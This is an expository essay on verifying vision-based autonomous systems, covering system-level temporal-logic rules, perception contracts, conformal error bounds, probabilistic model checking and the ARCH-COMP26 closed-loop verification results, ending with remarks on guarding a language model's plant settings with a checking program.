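Nobody can write down which pictures show an obstacle, but it is easy to say what a car should do about one. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers specify the vehicle when they cannot specify its perception. Their example is an automatic emergency brake. A network looks for obstacles in camera pictures, and a controller slows the car if necessary. The rule for this closed loop is

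G [AV moving ⟹ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

where x_AV is the position of the autonomous vehicle, x_env is the position of an object near it, and Δ is the smallest safe distance. In words, while the vehicle moves, its distance to any obstacle exceeds Δ. The formula contains no pixels and doesn't mention the network.

### Requirements that extend over time

G is short for "globally" and means "at every moment". It comes from signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A drive satisfies the rule only if the condition in brackets is true throughout. If Δ is 5 metres, a car that brakes and stops 6 metres from a wall satisfies the rule, but one that stops 4 metres away breaks it because it was still moving when it passed the 5-metre mark. A parked car satisfies the rule at any distance from the wall.

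Another operator, F, means "eventually" and can carry a time limit. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use both operators to require an emergency stop within five seconds of seeing a pedestrian:

G (pedestrian ⟹ F[0,5] speed = 0)

The word "pedestrian" causes no problem here if it refers to a person's actual position on the road, which is part of the state of the world. If it refers to the network's detections, a network that never detects anyone satisfies the formula.

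The braking rule is also a partial specification, since a car that never moves satisfies it. It needs assumptions about everyone else on the road too, because no controller can keep 5 metres away from a crate that falls off a lorry 3 metres ahead of a moving car. A fixed Δ suits only some speeds, since 5 metres is generous in a car park but very little on a motorway.

### From the car's rule to the network's

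A proof of the braking rule needs some fact about the network that isn't in the rule itself. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. After every metre of travel, a network uses a picture to estimate the distance to the wall. Once an estimate is 40 metres or less, the controller brakes fully until the car stops. Δ is again 5 metres, so braking has to start with more than 30 metres left.

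Suppose the network never overestimates the distance by more than 9 metres. For the first picture taken from 31 metres or less, the estimate is at most 40 metres, so the car brakes if it hasn't already. It still has more than 30 metres left, so the rule holds.

The vehicle's rule doesn't determine a single requirement for the network. Underestimates only make the car brake early, so the rule permits them at any size. It also permits the network to miss the wall completely in nine pictures in a row if it reads the tenth correctly. Any requirement engineers choose also depends on the controller. If the controller brakes at 50 metres instead of 40, the permitted overestimate rises from 9 metres to 19.

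This is useful to know, because it shows which errors matter. Seshia and colleagues make the same point about attacks on classifiers, since many misclassifications have no effect on the vehicle. But the requirement still contains the true distance:

for every picture x taken d metres from a wall: N(x) ≤ d + 9

No formula over pixel values picks out the pictures taken 31 metres from a wall, so the network's specification again lacks a precondition. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. In earlier work, some of them derived constraints on a network's inputs from a rule for the whole system, but these constraints only guide the search for counterexamples and do not specify the network.

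### Perception contracts

Engineers can separate the part of the argument that has formulas from the part that doesn't. Let x be the state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, and let e stand for conditions such as the light and the road surface. The camera s produces a picture, the network h reads it, the controller g chooses an action, and the equations of motion f give the next state:

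next x = f(x, g(h(s(x, e))))

A *perception contract* M lists, for each state and set of conditions, the network outputs that the proof allows for. It comes with two claims about a set I of acceptable states:

- *Safety*: for every x in I and every output z in M(x, e), the next state f(x, g(z)) is also in I.
- *Conformance*: the real output h(s(x, e)) always lies in M(x, e).

If both claims are true, a vehicle that starts in I never leaves it. The safety claim doesn't involve pictures, so a verifier can prove it from the equations of motion and the controller's code. The conformance claim covers the camera and the network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes earlier contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, whose designers checked conformance only on recorded inputs and outputs. The runway proofs that used an image generator had a similar gap, between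 the generator and the real camera.

The choice of I has a large effect on what the network must do. Suppose a car is y metres from the centre of its lane and, at each step, steers back by half of its estimated offset ŷ:

new y = y − 0.5·ŷ

If engineers require that the offset never grow, the estimate for a positive y must lie between 0 and 4·y. At 1 centimetre from the centre, the estimate must be between 0 and 4 centimetres, and at the centre it must be exact. If they require only that the offset stay within 1 metre, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1 metre everywhere in that range. Both requirements keep the car in its lane, but a camera can realistically meet only the second.

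Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, ran into this problem with a simulated electric car. Its network, LaneNet, finds lane markings, from which a program calculates the car's offset and its angle to the lane. The car must not get more than 2 metres from the centre. The researchers divided the states with offsets of up to 1.2 metres and angles of up to 15 degrees into cells, and built M in three steps:

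1. For each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical output from the true offset and angle, using at least 300 simulated pictures.
2. Find the output closest to this prediction that would make the car's tracking error grow, where the tracking error combines offset and angle.
3. Allow every output that is closer to the prediction than that.

M is therefore as wide as safety permits, regardless of the network's errors. The researchers put M into the C code of the controller and vehicle model, and a program verifier confirmed that the tracking error never grows. They then measured how often the network's real outputs fall inside M. With 160 cells, the share exceeded 90% in several but was close to zero in others, including those for a car that is centred and pointing straight ahead.

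Hsieh and colleagues explain the failure near the centre much as in the small example: an error that is almost zero can't shrink at every step unless perception is almost perfect. They consider this a minor problem because a centred car is in no danger. That is reasonable, but the proof still lacks support in the states where a well-steered car spends most of its time. When they measured the tracking error in other ways, the centre remained a weak spot, but the other cells with poor conformance changed. With the original measure, those cells formed a diagonal band in which offset and angle roughly cancel out. When only the offset counted, the band followed the line of zero offset, and with a third measure only a spot around the centre remained. The network was the same throughout, so the pattern depends partly on the choice of proof.

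Conformance also improved when the tests included only two-lane roads, not four-lane or six-lane ones. Engineers can use such results to decide which roads and lighting conditions to allow for autonomous driving.

Hsieh and colleagues' other example, a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, shows that rules for whole systems can contain mistakes too. The robot hits the plants if it strays more than 0.228 metres from the middle, and its network becomes unreliable if it turns by more than 30 degrees. They want to avoid both, but their formula for the unsafe states joins the two conditions with "and". Read literally, the formula counts a robot as safe if it drives into the plants while pointing almost straight ahead. This is probably a slip in writing, since the proof works with the tracking error.

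### Error bounds with a known probability

We can infer little about a whole drive from a conformance of 90%. If each picture independently had a 90% chance of producing an output inside M, the chance that 100 pictures in a row all did would be about 0.003%. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading their percentages as probabilities of safety, because they sampled states and conditions evenly and a real car doesn't encounter them evenly.

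*Conformal prediction* can bound the network's largest error over a whole drive. Suppose engineers record the network's largest error in each of 99 drives. If the next drive takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded value is therefore at most 5%. The engineers don't need to know anything about the network or how its errors are distributed.

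One bound for all states is often too loose, since a network may be accurate in most states and poor in a few. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each. The bounds' failure probabilities can add up, so to keep the overall probability at 5% with seven regions, each bound may fail with a probability of only 5%/7, or about 0.7%. That takes at least 139 recorded drives, compared with 19 for a single region.

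A verifier then assumes the bounds hold and computes, for each step, a set containing every state the system can reach. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole drive with at least 95% probability.

Waite and colleagues tested this on *mountain car*, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a greyscale picture, while the controller receives the true speed. They trained the network on pictures with altered contrast, then simulated 4,000 drives with blurred pictures. They used half the drives to choose the regions and calculate the bounds, and kept the other half for testing. The table gives the size of the largest reachable set over 90 steps, where smaller is better.

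| How the error bound varies | Largest reachable set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 0.939 | 18 minutes |
| with time (an earlier method) | 0.225 | 17 minutes |
| over 3 optimised regions | 0.203 | 35 minutes |
| over 7 equal regions | 0.203 | 162 minutes |
| over 7 optimised regions | 0.115 | 87 minutes |

Seven well-chosen regions roughly halve the size of the set compared with the earlier method, but take five times as long, because when a set straddles several regions, the verifier must follow each possibility separately. Adding regions doesn't always make the set smaller. Five equal regions gave a set of size 0.520, more than twice as large as four did.

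The 95% is an average over the starting positions of the recorded drives, which ranged from −0.55 to −0.45. The sets in the table are for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. If all the failures happened in this narrower range, up to a quarter of the drives starting there could leave the sets and the theorem would still hold. Waite and colleagues also computed the sets for the full range, and their method again gave tighter sets than the earlier one at every step.

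The guarantee also requires that the recorded drives use the same controller and come from the same conditions as the drives it covers, so two hundred drives in dry weather support no conclusion about rain. Waite and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the equations of motion are exact, although they say that the method can handle random disturbances. A later article, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), reports tighter results than earlier methods in two case studies.

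### Taking the guarantee to a new environment

Peper and colleagues deal with changed conditions directly. They divide the states into cells and the network's errors into ranges, then count how often each range occurs in each cell. If 20 of 1,000 pictures from a cell produce a large error, the true rate is probably near 2%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. A program called a probabilistic model checker then looks for the combination of rates within these intervals that makes the system least safe. The result has two layers:

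P_data [ P_run (safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

Here β is the maximum share of unsafe runs, and α is the probability that the recorded data were misleading. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.05, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs are safe. Waite and colleagues instead use a single 95% probability that covers bad luck in both the recorded drives and the new drive.

For a new environment, engineers collect data and calculate the probability, for each cell, that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. The old safety result probably still applies if this probability is high. If it is low, the network may be behaving differently, and the old proof no longer supports a conclusion.

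The weak point is how to combine the cells. Peper and colleagues found the lowest value too sensitive to cells with little data, so they recommend the median. But the median can be 99% even if almost half of the cells have values near zero, and these might be the ones where the car is closest to an obstacle. Even the lowest value can be too optimistic, since the old result carries over only if *every* cell fits. With 100 independent cells at 99% each, the probability that all of them fit is about 37%. The median is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim about the whole system, though it is a sensible warning signal that the environment has changed.

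### One network, two verdicts

If a network receives measured quantities instead of pictures, a verifier can analyze the whole loop without statistics. An annual competition tests tools on such problems, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results. The results also show why a proof about the network alone can't establish whether the system is safe.

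One of the competition's problems is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine small networks, one for each piece of advice it could have given previously. At the start, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards it. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart in height after each of the first ten seconds. Five of the nine pieces of advice let the pilot choose how strongly to respond, so the competition considers a pilot who always chooses the middle option and one who always chooses the worst.

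| Descent at the start, in feet per second | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | counterexample |
| 25.5 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 28.5 | counterexample | counterexample |

Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, independently reached all eight verdicts. At 22.5 feet per second, the networks and the starting positions are the same in both columns, and only the pilot differs. A property of the networks alone, like the ten properties of ACAS Xu, can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include the pilot.

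Some of the counterexamples are not evidence of bad advice. At 28.5 feet per second, no network could have met the requirement, because even the strongest climb that the problem permits, started immediately, leaves the aircraft less than 98 feet apart after two seconds.

The requirement is also questionable. The problem's designers define a near collision as less than 100 feet of vertical *and* less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, and the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation. The formula therefore forbids small differences in height while the aircraft are still far apart, and it stops checking 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation.

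How often the controller updates can also change the result. In another problem, a network has to swing a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does when the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can handle only controllers that react continuously, and it found a starting point from which the pendulum reaches the range too late with the same network. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

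### Closed-loop tools in 2026

All four tools in the competition proved a rule much like the braking rule of Seshia and colleagues. A car follows another, which suddenly slows down, and a network with five layers of 20 units controls the car's acceleration. For five seconds, the distance between them must satisfy

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4·(own speed)

The safe distance grows with speed, which avoids the weakness of a fixed Δ. The slowest proof took 3.2 seconds. But the network receives the distance and speeds as numbers, so the proof doesn't depend on a camera.

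None of the 12 problems involves images. The networks have at most about a thousand units and 12 inputs, far fewer than the image classifiers in the competition for isolated networks. The problems are the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts have hardly changed, although one tool, JuliaReach, has become much faster.

Closed loops are difficult to verify because the analysis of each step starts from the overestimate of the previous one. Suppose a controller halves an offset x at every step by subtracting 0.5·x, and x starts between −1 and 1. After ten steps the offset is at most 0.001 in either direction. Interval arithmetic treats x and 0.5·x as independent, so its range grows by half at each step and reaches ±58 after ten. The competition's tools track such dependencies much better, but they still lose some precision at every step.

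On harder problems, the tools differ in speed and in how much they can prove. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes to prove that a drone reaches its target height and stays there, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach proved this only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. For a cart that balances a pole and receives a new command every 0.02 seconds, CORA's proof covers 40% of the starting range in each of four quantities, or 2.6% of the starting states by volume. No tool has solved a spacecraft docking problem in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target, even though simulated runs look stable.

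The training method can make the proof easier, as it does for image classifiers. In one problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle, and CORA verified two controllers for it. Verification took 412 seconds for the controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states at once.

### Networks with no larger system around them

Seshia and colleagues argue for system-level rules "at least for engineered systems", and the examples show why this qualification matters. A car has a position and a speed, known equations predict both, and the requirement concerns the same quantities. Without such quantities and equations, engineers cannot build a contract or compute reachable states.

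Sometimes the network is the whole system, as in Seshia and colleagues' example of a network that decides on loan applications. The bank can still require monotonicity, because the inputs have names. A general-purpose language model usually has no named inputs. Engineers could instead try to specify the effects of its answers, for instance that nobody comes to harm by following its advice. To prove this, they would need variables that describe the people concerned, a formula for harm in terms of those variables, and equations that predict what people do after reading an answer.

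Specifying the whole system can help when, for example, a language model only proposes settings for a chemical plant. Engineers can write limits on temperature and pressure, and a separate program can reject any setting it can't prove will keep the plant within those limits. The proof then concerns the plant and the checking program, so the language model needs no specification. This works as long as the model can affect the world only through those settings. If the model also writes messages to the operators, the proof doesn't cover what the operators do in response.
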